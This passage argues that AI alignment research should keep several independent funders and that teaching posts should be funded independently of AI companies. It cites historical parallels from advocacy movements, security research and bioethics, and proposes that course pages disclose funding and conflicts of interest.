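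**Alignment would benefit from keeping several independent funders.** *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* suggests that a field can support different approaches through the way it distributes resources. Muehlhauser found that the environmental and animal advocacy movements, unlike bioethics, grew mostly through many small funders, so a field does not have to depend on a few large ones. But small funders rarely have the money to start an institute, and researchers who apply to many of them spend more time writing proposals. A few large funders can also correct a mistake quickly, as the American conservative legal movement's funders did when they criticised their own strategy and changed it. Having several funders helps most when they use different advisers, since funders who consult the same people may reject the same ideas.

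**Teaching posts should be funded independently of AI companies.** In 1997 Spafford asked Congress to support new and existing centres of security research, when companies were hiring most of the few new PhDs. Teachers and institutions may also lose money if they criticise a sponsor, as happened when Eli Lilly withdrew its donation after the *Hastings Center Report* criticised Prozac. Long-term posts paid for by universities, governments or endowments would reduce both problems, though they would have to compete with company salaries.

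Independent teachers would also know less about the newest models than someone like Barak, who works part time at OpenAI. A department could invite company researchers to lecture and have someone with no stake in their companies design the syllabus and mark the work. Navaie's code would have researchers disclose their funding, their conflicts of interest and any access that outsiders lack. The same disclosure on a course page would let students see which claims their teacher has to take from a company without being able to check them.
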